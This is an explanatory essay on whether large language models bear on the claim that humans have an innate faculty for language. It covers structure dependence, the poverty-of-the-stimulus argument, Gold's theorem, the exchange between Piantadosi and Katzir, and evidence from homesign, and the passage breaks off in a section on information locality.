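# Do large language models show that human language needs an innate faculty?

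## What is said to be innate, and how a language model learns

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether children need to be born with knowledge specific to language in order to learn a language. Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics in the late 1950s, argued that they do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the dispute because they learn a great deal of grammar from text without anyone programming it into them.

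Both sides cite these models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) takes their success as evidence that the biases a language learner needs can be softer, and less specific to language, than generative linguists have assumed. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that children must learn language quite differently, because the models need an enormous amount of text and reportedly learn languages no human could.

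### Three claims about innateness

The innate language faculty is a capacity for language that includes constraints specific to language. Linguists often call its initial state universal grammar. *Structures, Not Strings* (Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, 2015), co-written by Chomsky, uses that term for the inborn mental structures, dedicated to language, that guide a child's learning. In *Innateness and Language*, Dupre adopts a definition on which a trait is innate to the extent that its structure does not come from what the organism has picked up from its surroundings, so a trait that matures years after birth can still be innate.

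Generative linguists have revised the contents of universal grammar several times. In the 1960s they proposed that children are born knowing which kinds of rule are possible and having a method for ranking the grammars that fit what they hear. By the 1980s they proposed principles that hold in every language, plus parameters that vary between languages. One parameter determines whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese, and a child might need only a few sentences to set it. The Minimalist Program of the 1990s tried to reduce the language-specific part to one operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one ("read" and "that book" into "read that book"). Dupre explains that one motive for this reduction was evolutionary, since human language is young by biological standards and every innate piece of grammar needs an explanation of how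 it evolved.

In *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, Dąbrowska (2015), a critic of the idea, collected estimates of the number of parameters that ranged from "only a few" to figures implying thousands. She complains that proponents agree on little beyond the existence of universal grammar. A result from language models that counts against one version of the hypothesis may therefore not count against another.

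Much of the argument also runs together claims that need separate support:

1. Humans are born able to learn language.
2. Humans are born with biases that help them learn it.
3. Some of those biases are specific to language.

Only the third claim is in dispute. Chomsky remarked that denying that language is innate means saying "there is no difference between my granddaughter, a rock and a rabbit", since only the granddaughter will learn English from living among English speakers. Dąbrowska replies that nobody denies this difference. The remark supports the first claim, which her side accepts.

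The second claim is also common ground. Dupre calls the idea that the mind is a blank slate incoherent and says the debate has moved far beyond it. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who rejects universal grammar, still posits inborn abilities to recognize patterns, direct attention, work out what other people have in mind, and cooperate with them. These abilities are domain-general, meaning that they also serve other kinds of learning, whereas a domain-specific bias serves only language.

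In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues defend the third claim. They divide the influences on a child's language into innate factors specific to language, innate factors that are general, outside stimuli, and natural law (the kind of physical constraint that makes dividing cells form spheres). They want to keep the first as small as possible, but they think it cannot be zero, because something has to lead the infant to pick language out of the surrounding noise. Dąbrowska points instead to the broader human ability to recognize what others intend to communicate. So showing that children bring something to the task, or that they bring more than a computer, does not by itself show that what they bring is specific to language.

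### Structure dependence

The standard candidate for an inborn constraint is structure dependence, the property that grammatical rules refer to phrases and their nesting and not to a word's numerical position. Take a sentence that Dupre uses, following Chomsky: "The man who is tall is in the room." It contains "is" twice. To turn it into a yes-no question, an English speaker moves one of them to the front. The choice depends on how the sentence divides into phrases:

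```
sentence
├── subject
│   ├── the man
│   └── relative clause: who IS tall
└── predicate
    ├── IS
    └── in the room
```

In "The man who is tall is in the room", the first "is" belongs to a clause inside the subject, and the second belongs to the main clause. The second one moves to form the question: "Is the man who is tall in the room?" A rule that moved the first "is" would produce "*Is the man who tall is in the room?" (the asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence). A rule that always moved the second "is" would fail with a longer subject, such as "the man who is taller than the man who is short", which already contains two. A subject can be any length, so no fixed count finds the right verb in every sentence.

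The same reliance on nesting appears outside questions. "Anybody" normally needs a negative word such as "not", and Everaert and colleagues compare "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" with the ungrammatical "*The book I did not buy appealed to anybody". "Not" comes before "anybody" in both, but in the second it is inside the relative clause that describes the book, so it does not meet that need. They find this puzzling, since a rule based on word order would take much less computation.

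A learner who has met only short pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" has no evidence for choosing between the rules "move the first 'is'" and "move the main 'is'", because each sentence contains only one "is". Something in the learner must therefore favor one rule. This is called inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) illustrates it with a few points on a graph. A straight line and a wildly curving one both pass through all the points but predict different positions for the next one. Most people choose the straight line, a preference that does not come from the points themselves.

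Every learner needs some inductive bias. Futrell and Mahowald compare asking how much can be learned from data alone to asking how close a runner can get to the finish without saying where the runner started. Universal grammar is one hypothesis about the bias that children have. In its traditional form, it is a hard limit that makes some grammars unavailable to the child. A bias can also be soft, meaning a preference that enough contrary evidence can overcome, and a soft bias may also be innate and specific to language. Chomsky's side argues that children hear too little to reach the structure-dependent rule without inborn help. Whether that is true depends on what children hear and what other biases they have.

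### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" should get high probabilities and "refrigerator" a tiny one. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence, given the words before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence. In practice, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.

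The simplest language models count word sequences. A bigram model estimates how often each word follows the one before it, and longer versions take in a few more words. Such a model can miss the agreement in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb must agree with "keys" but the word just before it is "cabinet". A counting model needs a window of at least five words to connect "keys" with "are", and even that is too short if the phrase between them is longer.

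Modern language models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes the training. Researchers start with random weights, so the untrained model produces nonsense. They feed it text, and it predicts each next word. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After a great many repetitions, the output becomes fluent.

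Today's large language models use a kind of network called a transformer, whose distinctive part is a mechanism called attention. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. At its heart, attention is a weighted sum of such vectors, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put it in *Transformers*. To update the vector at one position, the network mixes in information from earlier positions, a lot from some and hardly any from others. The steps are these:

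- From each token's vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The weights that produce them come from training.
- It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. A closer match gives a higher score.
- It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
- It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

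The output at position i is the sum of α_ij × v_j over all positions j up to and including i, where α_ij is the weight on position j when computing the output at i, and v_j is the value at j.

To predict the word after "The keys to the cabinet", the model starts from the vector at "cabinet". If training has produced a query there that matches the key at "keys", the vector takes up information from "keys", including that it is plural, which can make "are" more probable than "is". The plural noun could still receive a large weight if it were much further back. The original transformer ran eight of these comparisons in parallel in each layer, and models commonly stack between 12 and 96 layers, each working on the output of the one below.

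The designers of a language model choose a tokenizer, which cuts text into units, and an architecture, which includes the number of layers, the attention mechanism, a way of encoding each token's position, and a final step that turns vectors into probabilities. They also set an objective, which is to predict the next token well. They do not build in the categories of noun, verb, phrase or subject, or a rule for forming questions. If a trained model treats "keys" as the subject of "are", it does so because of weights that training produced.

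This is why people on one side of the debate describe the models as learners without linguistic knowledge. The models do start without explicit linguistic rules, but their architecture may still have a less obvious bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* notes that attention picks out links between words that are not adjacent, and that such an architecture might encode something like an unintended preference for hierarchy.

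### How researchers test what a model has learned

Even a good model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one, so comparing their probabilities is not a reliable test of the model's grammar. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

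Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "*The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the words before the verb are identical, so the topic and its plausibility don't affect the comparison. A full experiment adds the matching sentences with "key", in case the model gives "are" the higher probability everywhere. On a set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and in 79% of cases when it was singular. People score 85% on the task. But a pass does not show which rule the model used. Simple counting models also do fairly well on some published sets of minimal pairs, which is a reason to be careful with any single score.

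The other common measure, perplexity, covers all the words in a text. It measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. If a model assigns a text of N words a total probability of P, its perplexity is P raised to the power −1/N. Suppose a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1/20. For a text of ten words, P is (1/20)¹⁰ and the perplexity is 20. This is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words each time, which is why *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describes perplexity as a kind of branching factor. A model that predicted every word correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

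Perplexity is an average, so it can hide large differences in how well a model predicts individual words. A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/200 has a perplexity of 20 over the two, the same as a model that gives each word 1/20. Only a few words in a normal text depend on any particular rule of grammar, so a model could get that rule wrong every time with little effect on its perplexity. Minimal pairs are therefore better for testing a single rule, while perplexity is better for measuring how well a model has learned a language overall.

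### Experimental models and frontier models

In this literature, "language model" refers to two different kinds of system. One kind is the frontier model, among the most capable that companies have built at a given time. Developers train frontier models on trillions of words or more, and usually train them further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives tens of trillions of tokens for recent models such as Meta's Llama, and estimates ranging from 2 to 7 million words a year for what a child hears. Dąbrowska estimates that a child hears about 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day. By these figures, a frontier model's training text is hundreds of thousands of times larger than what a young child hears.

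Experimental models are much smaller, often modeled on GPT-2, and researchers train them from scratch, so they control everything the model receives. They can restrict the text to 10 or 100 million tokens, remove every example of some construction, or scramble the word order according to a rule. They then compare the result with an identical network trained on ordinary English. Nobody could run such experiments on a child, and Isabel Papadimitriou, a computational linguist who has run them on models, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no animal model of language" and that language models are the first thing on which researchers can intervene.

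A frontier model can show that a system without hand-written grammar can learn to produce fluent, grammatical English, which many linguists once doubted. It cannot show that the amount of language a child receives would have been enough. To test that, researchers need a model trained on a comparable amount, and to test whether a particular kind of sentence is necessary for learning a rule, they need one trained without it. But when one of these small models fails on a construction, the cause may as easily be the size of the network, the training method or the kind of text as a missing innate constraint.

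## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and the argument from language models

Chomsky's main argument for an innate language faculty is that adults know more about their language than a general-purpose learner could have worked out from what they heard as children, so they must have supplied the rest themselves. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because its premise is that the language children hear contains too little information to determine the grammar they all arrive at. Its weakness was always that nobody could say with confidence what a general-purpose learner would work out. Language models offer a way to find out, and critics of Chomsky have used them to argue against the need for an innate faculty.

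### The argument applied to English questions

Dupre sets the argument out as a template that can take any piece of grammar. For English yes/no questions it looks like this (an auxiliary is a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will"):

1. Children learning English come to know that a yes/no question begins with the auxiliary of the main clause.
2. The sentences they hear rarely or never show that this rule is right and that "front the first auxiliary" is wrong.
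3. A learner with only general-purpose methods would not arrive at the main-clause rule from those sentences.
4. So children have some innate help in learning the rule.
5. That help is specific to language.
6. So children have an innate bias specific to language.

Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions. The others are factual claims, and critics have attacked every one. But a critic has to show that every piece of grammar can be learned without a bias specific to language, while a defender has to show only that one piece can't be. Dupre adds that the defender needs to show only that some children learn the rule without hearing the evidence, even if others hear it.

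As with the earlier example of the man who is tall, the two rules give different results only when the subject contains an auxiliary of its own:

| Statement | Front the first auxiliary | Front the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. | *Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy? | Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy? |

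Chomsky held that the first-auxiliary rule is simpler because it refers only to word order. A general-purpose learner who had heard only short questions should therefore choose that rule and make the starred mistake. He also concluded that the innate help is specific to language, because the correct rule refers to subjects and main clauses.

Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) tested whether children make the mistake. According to Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, the experimenters gave children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". To comply, a child had to turn a statement with two auxiliaries into a question. None of the children produced a question like the starred one.

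Children do occasionally make the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) heard questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" from six- and seven-year-olds when they tested auxiliaries other than "is". Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) cite this experiment in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, and point out that children also make errors that fit neither rule neatly, such as "Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?" Still, children mostly avoid the first-auxiliary mistake, and that needs an explanation.

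### How often children hear the deciding sentences

The deciding sentences are questions in which the fronted auxiliary has moved past another auxiliary inside the subject. Chomsky claimed that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without meeting one. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, searched for such questions and found some in every collection of text they tried. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the fifteenth question was of this kind ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"). The 180th was a yes/no question with two forms of "be" ("Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?").

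Toddlers don't learn from newspapers, so they also looked at transcripts of adults talking to a girl called Nina. In one session, recorded when she was just over two, they found three examples, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Although this isn't a yes/no question, its auxiliary has also moved past a subject that contains another auxiliary.

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. They assumed a total of 10 million words by age three, a low figure that came from a study of 42 children and applied to families on welfare. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of what parents say to children is questions, which gives 750,000 questions. If 1% of those are deciding questions, the child hears 7,500 of them by age three. Even if the 1% is ten times too high, the child hears 750.

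Legate and Yang replied that the session Pullum and Scholz had chosen was the richest of the 56 in Nina's transcripts. They counted the deciding questions in all 56, and Legate had done the same for a boy called Adam:

| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Deciding yes/no questions | Deciding questions with "where", "what" etc. | Deciding share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 | 0.068% |
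| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 | 0.045% |

The type of question that Chomsky discussed never occurs in 66,871 sentences. To judge whether the 18 deciding questions of other types would be enough, Legate and Yang looked for another either-or choice that children settle at about the same age. Until about their third birthday, English-speaking children often leave out the subject of a sentence. The evidence that English requires a subject comes from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a man here", which make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. If two choices are equally hard and children settle both by three, the evidence for each should be about equally common. In Nina's transcripts, deciding questions make up 0.03% of all sentences, so they are one fortieth as common as the sentences with "there".

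The two sides disagree less about the numbers than they seem to. If the rates from Nina's and Adam's transcripts applied to the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's estimate, a child would hear about 340 to 510 deciding questions by age three, not far below Pullum and Scholz's fallback figure of 750. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) put the amount of direct evidence at 0.22% in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, whose child-like training text mixes transcribed speech with simple written English. Chomsky's claim about a lifetime was therefore exaggerated, but the evidence is rare, and nobody has established how many examples a learner needs.

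The benchmark from missing subjects is not conclusive, because it rests on the assumption that a child learns each rule only from examples of the construction itself. If children can infer the rule for questions from other kinds of sentence, the rarity of questions that show which rule is correct matters much less.

Pullum and Scholz credit Robert Freidin with pointing out a further complication. A deciding question shows that fronting the main clause's auxiliary is allowed, but not that fronting the first auxiliary is forbidden, so it is compatible with a looser rule, "front any auxiliary". To reject the looser rule, a learner has to draw a conclusion from what people do not say.

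### Learning from what is missing and from other constructions

Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating beliefs in light of evidence, shows how such a conclusion is possible. Suppose a learner is choosing between a narrow grammar that allows 10 types of sentence and a broad one that allows those 10 and 10 more. Assume that speakers pick each sentence type independently and at random from those their grammar allows. A type that both grammars allow then has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow grammar and 1/20 under the broad one, so each sentence of that type favors the narrow grammar by a factor of 2.

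After five of them, the factor is

(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32.

If the learner began by thinking the broad grammar ten times more likely, the odds are now 32 to 10, or 3.2 to 1, in favor of the narrow one. The narrow grammar became the more likely one at the fourth sentence, since 2³ is 8 and 2⁴ is 16. Nobody has told the learner that the ten extra types are ungrammatical, but their absence becomes less probable under the broad grammar with each new sentence. The calculation uses nothing specific to language, and it likewise penalizes a grammar that allows both "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" and "*Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

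Perfors and colleagues applied this reasoning to real speech. They did not try to learn the rule for questions. They asked whether a learner with no initial preference for phrase structure would come to prefer it, given what adults said to Adam. They replaced each word with its category (noun, auxiliary and so on) and removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types, which left 2,336 distinct sentence patterns. Then they compared several kinds of grammar:

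- A list of all the patterns, which fits the data perfectly but needs 2,336 rules.
- A grammar in which any category can follow any other, which is very simple but fits badly.
- Regular grammars, which build sentences in one direction, word by word, without freely nested phrases.
- Context-free grammars, which build phrases out of smaller phrases and can use the same kind of phrase in different positions.

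Each grammar's score combined its simplicity with how tightly it fitted the patterns. On the full set, the best hand-built context-free grammar, with 120 rules, outscored the best hand-built regular grammar, with 169, by a factor of about 10⁴³. It scored higher because it can describe a noun phrase once and use that description for both subjects and objects, while a regular grammar has to repeat much of it. A context-free grammar also scored higher on the first hour of recordings alone, made when Adam was two years and three months old.

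The winning grammar could analyze "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although the data contained no question of that form, and it rejected "*Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars could not analyze either question. Adam's parents had used short questions and had used relative clauses ("that are alive") in statements. Because the winning grammar treats "eagles" and "eagles that are alive" as the same kind of phrase, either one can be the subject of a question. The short questions and the statements are indirect evidence, meaning related constructions from which a learner can infer the rule.

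The result depends on how the sentences are counted. Perfors and colleagues found that regular grammars scored best when they counted every repetition of a sentence as new evidence, which gave 21,671 sentences instead of 2,336 patterns. They recovered the original result with a model in which speakers sometimes build a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeat one from memory. That is a reasonable picture of conversation, but an added assumption. Their learner also starts with the word categories and the ability to represent nested phrases. They say the work shows what an ideal learner could infer, and they don't claim that children infer it this way.

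Berwick and colleagues object that this answers a different question. They want to explain how speakers know which meanings a string of words can have. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can only mean "Is it the case that eagles that fly can eat?" and not "Is it the case that eagles that can fly eat?", although the second question is also sensible. Another example is "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" Common sense suggests a question about whether a hiker who was lost kept walking in circles, but English speakers hear an odd question about whether someone kept a hiker who lost walking in circles.

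A grammar that only sorts strings into acceptable and unacceptable cannot explain the restrictions on meaning, and the context-free grammars that Perfors and colleagues used do not connect a question with the corresponding statement. Their work weakens the claim that children must be born expecting language to have phrases, but the restrictions on meaning still need an explanation. Any rule that a learner states in terms of phrases would be more likely to produce these restrictions than a rule about word order.

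### What Gold's theorem proves

People often cite a theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold (1967) as mathematical proof that children need innate grammar. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the language, in any order and with any repetitions, that includes every string at least once. After each string, the learner names a grammar. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite number of strings, it settles on a correct grammar and never changes its answer. To identify a class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class and every possible sequence.

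Gold proved that no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit if the class contains all the finite languages over some vocabulary and at least one infinite language.

A vocabulary with one word, "a", is enough to show why. The finite languages are all the finite sets of strings such as "a", "aa" and "aaa", and the infinite language contains every such string. An adversary who controls the sequence can repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a", which a learner that can identify every finite language must eventually do. The adversary then adds "aa" and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, then adds "aaa", and so on. The resulting sequence includes every string of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. If the class excludes the infinite language, the learner can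 succeed by always guessing exactly the set of strings it has heard so far.

Gold's theorem covers both the regular and the context-free languages, so a learner who hears only grammatical sentences and must succeed on every possible sequence of them has to rule out some languages in advance. This constrains theories of learning, but it falls far short of establishing universal grammar. The theorem does not show whether the restriction is specific to language. It also has no bearing on how much children hear, because Gold's learner receives unlimited examples.

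Most importantly, Gold's theorem concerns the worst case, in which sentences are chosen to mislead the learner, and parents do not choose their sentences that way. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, by Kodner, Payne and Heinz, explains that Gold himself showed every computable language to be learnable if a certain kind of computable process generates the sequence of sentences. The theorem also does not apply to the Bayesian learner, which assumes that sentences arrive with stable probabilities. Pullum and Scholz think that reading Gold's result as a refutation of learning from experience "grossly overstates" it.

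Kodner and colleagues defend a more careful use of this kind of mathematics. They note that every result in which a learner masters all computable languages requires unrealistic amounts of time and data, and that one well-known example, by Chater and Vitányi (2007), relies on calculations no computer could carry out. Learning from limited data in limited time requires a restricted set of hypotheses. They conclude that the mathematics supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It does support the claim that children have some innate help, but both sides already accept that, and the mathematics does not show whether the help is specific to language.

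### A strong claim and a weak one

Gold's learner has unlimited input, while the counts from Nina's and Adam's transcripts concern a few years of conversation. Discussions of language models often blur the corresponding claims about learners that have no bias specific to language:

- **Strong claim:** such a learner could not acquire a human grammar from any amount of text.
- **Weak claim:** such a learner could not acquire it from the language a child receives.

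Frontier models are a counterexample to the strong claim if their architecture has no hidden bias toward language. They routinely form questions with long, nested subjects, although nobody gave them the rule for doing so.

One traditional argument does rest on something close to the strong claim. Dupre calls it the logical problem of language acquisition, and it concerns how speakers know which constructions are impossible. From "Selim will sell his car", English speakers can form "What will Selim sell?", but from "Selim will sell his car and his bike" they cannot form "*What will Selim sell and his bike?" Adults rarely tell children that such questions are wrong, and hearing more good questions would not seem to help. But more good examples can help a system that learns by predicting the next word. Training raises the probability of the words that occur and lowers the probability of all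 others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A construction that never appears where it might be expected therefore becomes improbable, even if no one marks it as an error.

None of this refutes the weak claim, which is the one the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on. Frontier models train on far more words than a child hears, so their success does not show what a three-year-old could learn from a few years of conversation.

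### The argument from the models' success

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi made the best-known case against Chomsky from language models in a 2023 paper called *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. As an argument about innateness, it needs three premises:

1. A language model starts with no bias specific to language.
2. Its input is no richer than a child's.
3. It reaches the same knowledge of grammar that a child does.

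If all three are true, learning grammar from what children hear does not require a bias specific to language, and both the weak and the strong claims are false.

Piantadosi supports the premise about bias by describing the models' architecture as "relatively unconstrained". The premise about input was partly a forecast. He acknowledged that the models of the time needed enormous amounts of text, but he expected that methods for training on small datasets would "inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues dispute both points. They argue that engineers would have no reason to keep adjusting the architecture if it imposed no real constraints. They also saw little reason to expect progress with small datasets from an industry that had always improved its models by adding data.

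Researchers have since trained many models on child-scale input. Yang and colleagues found that after only 10 million words, models performed better than chance on classic poverty-of-the-stimulus constructions, though they learned less efficiently than children.

The three premises are hard to make true of the same model. Frontier models are the strongest candidates for having a speaker's knowledge of grammar, but their input is far richer than a child's. Small experimental models can be trained on input like a child's, but it is much less clear that they reach the same knowledge. Researchers could close this gap by building in helpful biases, as Piantadosi himself suggests, but Kodner and colleagues reply that such biases would be a form of universal grammar. That reply works only if the biases are specific to language, which a limit on memory, for example, would not be.

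The linguist Roni Katzir published a reply to Piantadosi in the same year. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which Katzir co-wrote, restates its main points. Part of the reply concerns the difference between what people know and how well they perform in the moment. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most people struggle with it. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased died" sounds better until they notice that a verb is missing. With more time, people correct their first impressions, and Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that a language model would. This objection is stronger against models that only assign probabilities than against newer ones, which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

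Katzir's reply also distinguishes correctness from probability. People recognize that some sentences are correct but unlikely, and that others, like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", are likely but incorrect. A model supplies probabilities, but it is unclear whether it represents correctness separately. Katzir aims these objections mainly at Piantadosi's proposal that language models are themselves good theories of human language. They affect the argument about innateness only if the missing distinction means that a model has not learned what a speaker knows.

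The rest of the reply addresses innateness directly. Children settle on rules about phrases after hearing very little evidence for them, and almost every language that linguists have studied in detail depends on phrases. Generative linguists explain both facts by assuming that children are born favoring such rules. Katzir sees nothing in current language models that would explain either fact.

Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026) summarizes newer work in which networks trained on roughly a child's input failed to learn how English moves question words like "what". One network improved considerably when the researchers added examples of the rarer constructions involved. This suggests that the natural input had too few of these examples for that network, as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument predicts. But the network might have lacked some general ability that children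 have, so its failure does not show that what it lacked is specific to language.

### Unnecessary is not the same as absent

Even if all three of Piantadosi's premises were true, they would show only that a learner can acquire grammar without a bias specific to language, not that children lack one. Kodner and colleagues compare using language models to draw conclusions about children to studying airplanes to find out how birds fly.

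Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the same point with a real case of innate knowledge. Honeybees navigate by the sun, so they need to know where it is at each time of day. Dyer and Dickinson (1994) let inexperienced bees forage only in the late afternoon, on a few sunny days. The bees' first morning flight was under a heavily overcast sky. They found the food, and in their dances back at the hive they correctly gave its direction relative to the morning sun. They had never seen the sun in that position, which was on the opposite side of the sky from where it had been on their earlier flights. A computer could learn the sun's path from enough observations without any innate knowledge of it, but that would not show that the bees' knowledge isn't innate.

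A sound argument from language models would still remove the main reason for believing in the bias. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, children must have the bias because they could not learn language without it. If they could, defenders of the bias would need other evidence for it.

### Children who had no language to copy

Some of that evidence comes from deaf children whose families do not sign. These children cannot hear the family's language and have no sign language to learn. Many of them invent a system of gestures, which researchers call homesign. Goldin-Meadow and Feldman (1977) argued that the structure in these systems must come from the children, who had no linguistic experience to take it from. Later research found that homesign shares many structural properties with spoken languages.

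A full language grew out of homesign in Nicaragua. From the late 1970s, new schools there brought together deaf children who had had little contact with one another. The sign language that emerged among them has the characteristic features of other human languages, although its first learners had no model for those features. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language arose in a similar way. Dupre sees a parallel in creoles, the languages that can develop when children grow up hearing a pidgin, a simplified code that adults use when they share no language. Within a generation, creoles can have nested clauses and tense markers that the pidgin lacked.

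This evidence does not depend on counting rare questions in a transcript. It also contrasts sharply with language models, which produce nonsense until they have trained on text. And it challenges a rival explanation of why languages are so learnable, that they have adapted to their learners over many generations. That might explain English or Mandarin, but Nicaraguan Sign Language is too young to have adapted in this way.

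The main objection is that innate structure need not be specific to language, and Dupre accepts that the step from one to the other needs further argument. Homesigners want to tell people things, and like everyone else they see events in terms of who did what to whom and can imitate, remember and find patterns. Any of these might lead isolated children to similar solutions, and the inborn but general abilities Tomasello describes would be enough to get them started. A new sign language also develops through use within a community, so not all of its structure has to be innate. Similarities between historically unconnected languages strengthen the case for innate structure, but we would expect them whether that structure served language alone or thinking in general.

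Dupre considers children's mistakes a better source of evidence, since children cannot have copied them from adults. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. The equivalent sentence in Mandarin means that he ordered at most one of them. Young children learning Mandarin nevertheless give it the English meaning, and children learning Japanese, Russian and Turkish do the same in their languages. Crain, Koring and Thornton (2017) attribute this to an innate preference for the narrower interpretation. The preference is useful because children will eventually hear a sentence that contradicts too narrow a meaning, but may never hear one that contradicts too broad a meaning.

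That bias closely resembles the Bayesian learner's preference for the narrower of two grammars, which follows from general principles of inference, so it may not be specific to language. It may not be universal either. Han, Lidz and Musolino (2007) studied a related ambiguity in Korean, where the input rarely shows which reading is correct, and found that children seem to settle on one reading at random.

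## Whether a transformer starts without biases toward language

The argument from the models' success works only if the learner starts with no bias specific to language. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) sets the same requirement for any test of whether general learning mechanisms are enough. Whether a transformer meets this requirement depends on which biases it has and on what "specific to language" means.

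### Every learner has biases

A transformer certainly has biases, because without them it could not generalize beyond its training data. Suppose two learners have each seen two strings of an unknown language, "ab" and "aabb". Learner A concludes that every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Learner B concludes that any number of a's can precede any number of b's. Both rules fit the data, but only B's allows "aab". Real networks also differ in this way. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, cite an experiment in which some architectures inferred rules about phrases, and others rules about word order, from the same ambiguous examples.

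The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, show that no set of biases is best for every possible task. Suppose that both learners now have to judge "aab" and "aaabbb". Four kinds of language are compatible with what they have seen so far:

| Is "aab" in the language? | Is "aaabbb" in the language? | Correct judgments by A | Correct judgments by B |
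|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| No | No | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

Learner B does better if the language contains both strings, and Learner A does better if it contains neither, but averaged over all four possibilities, every learner does equally well. In general, if every possible target counts equally, any two learning methods have the same average error on cases they have not seen.

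But actual languages, unlike random collections of strings, share regularities, and a learner whose biases fit those regularities can do better than chance on all of them. A transformer that learns English well must therefore have biases that fit English. Those biases need not be specific to language, because English may share the relevant regularities with many other things.

Piantadosi accepts that every model has biases, as Chemla and Nefdt point out. His premise must therefore be that none of the transformer's biases is specific to language.

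### Three meanings of "specific to language"

The phrase can mean at least three things:

- The bias mentions linguistic categories, such as noun or subject.
- The bias operates only on language, and not when the same learner deals with other material.
- The bias happens to suit language, whatever else it may be good for.

A bias can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the definition of Merge doesn't refer to nouns or verbs, but generative linguists regard Merge as specific to language.

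Transformers appear to have a preference for nearby words, and this preference suits human languages, so it is a good test case. Words that help predict each other tend to stand close together, which linguists call information locality. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of "big brown box". Boxes are often brown, so "brown" and "box" predict each other well, and "brown big box", which separates them, sounds odd.

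In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks learn languages more easily when nearby symbols are informative. They used m-local entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it.

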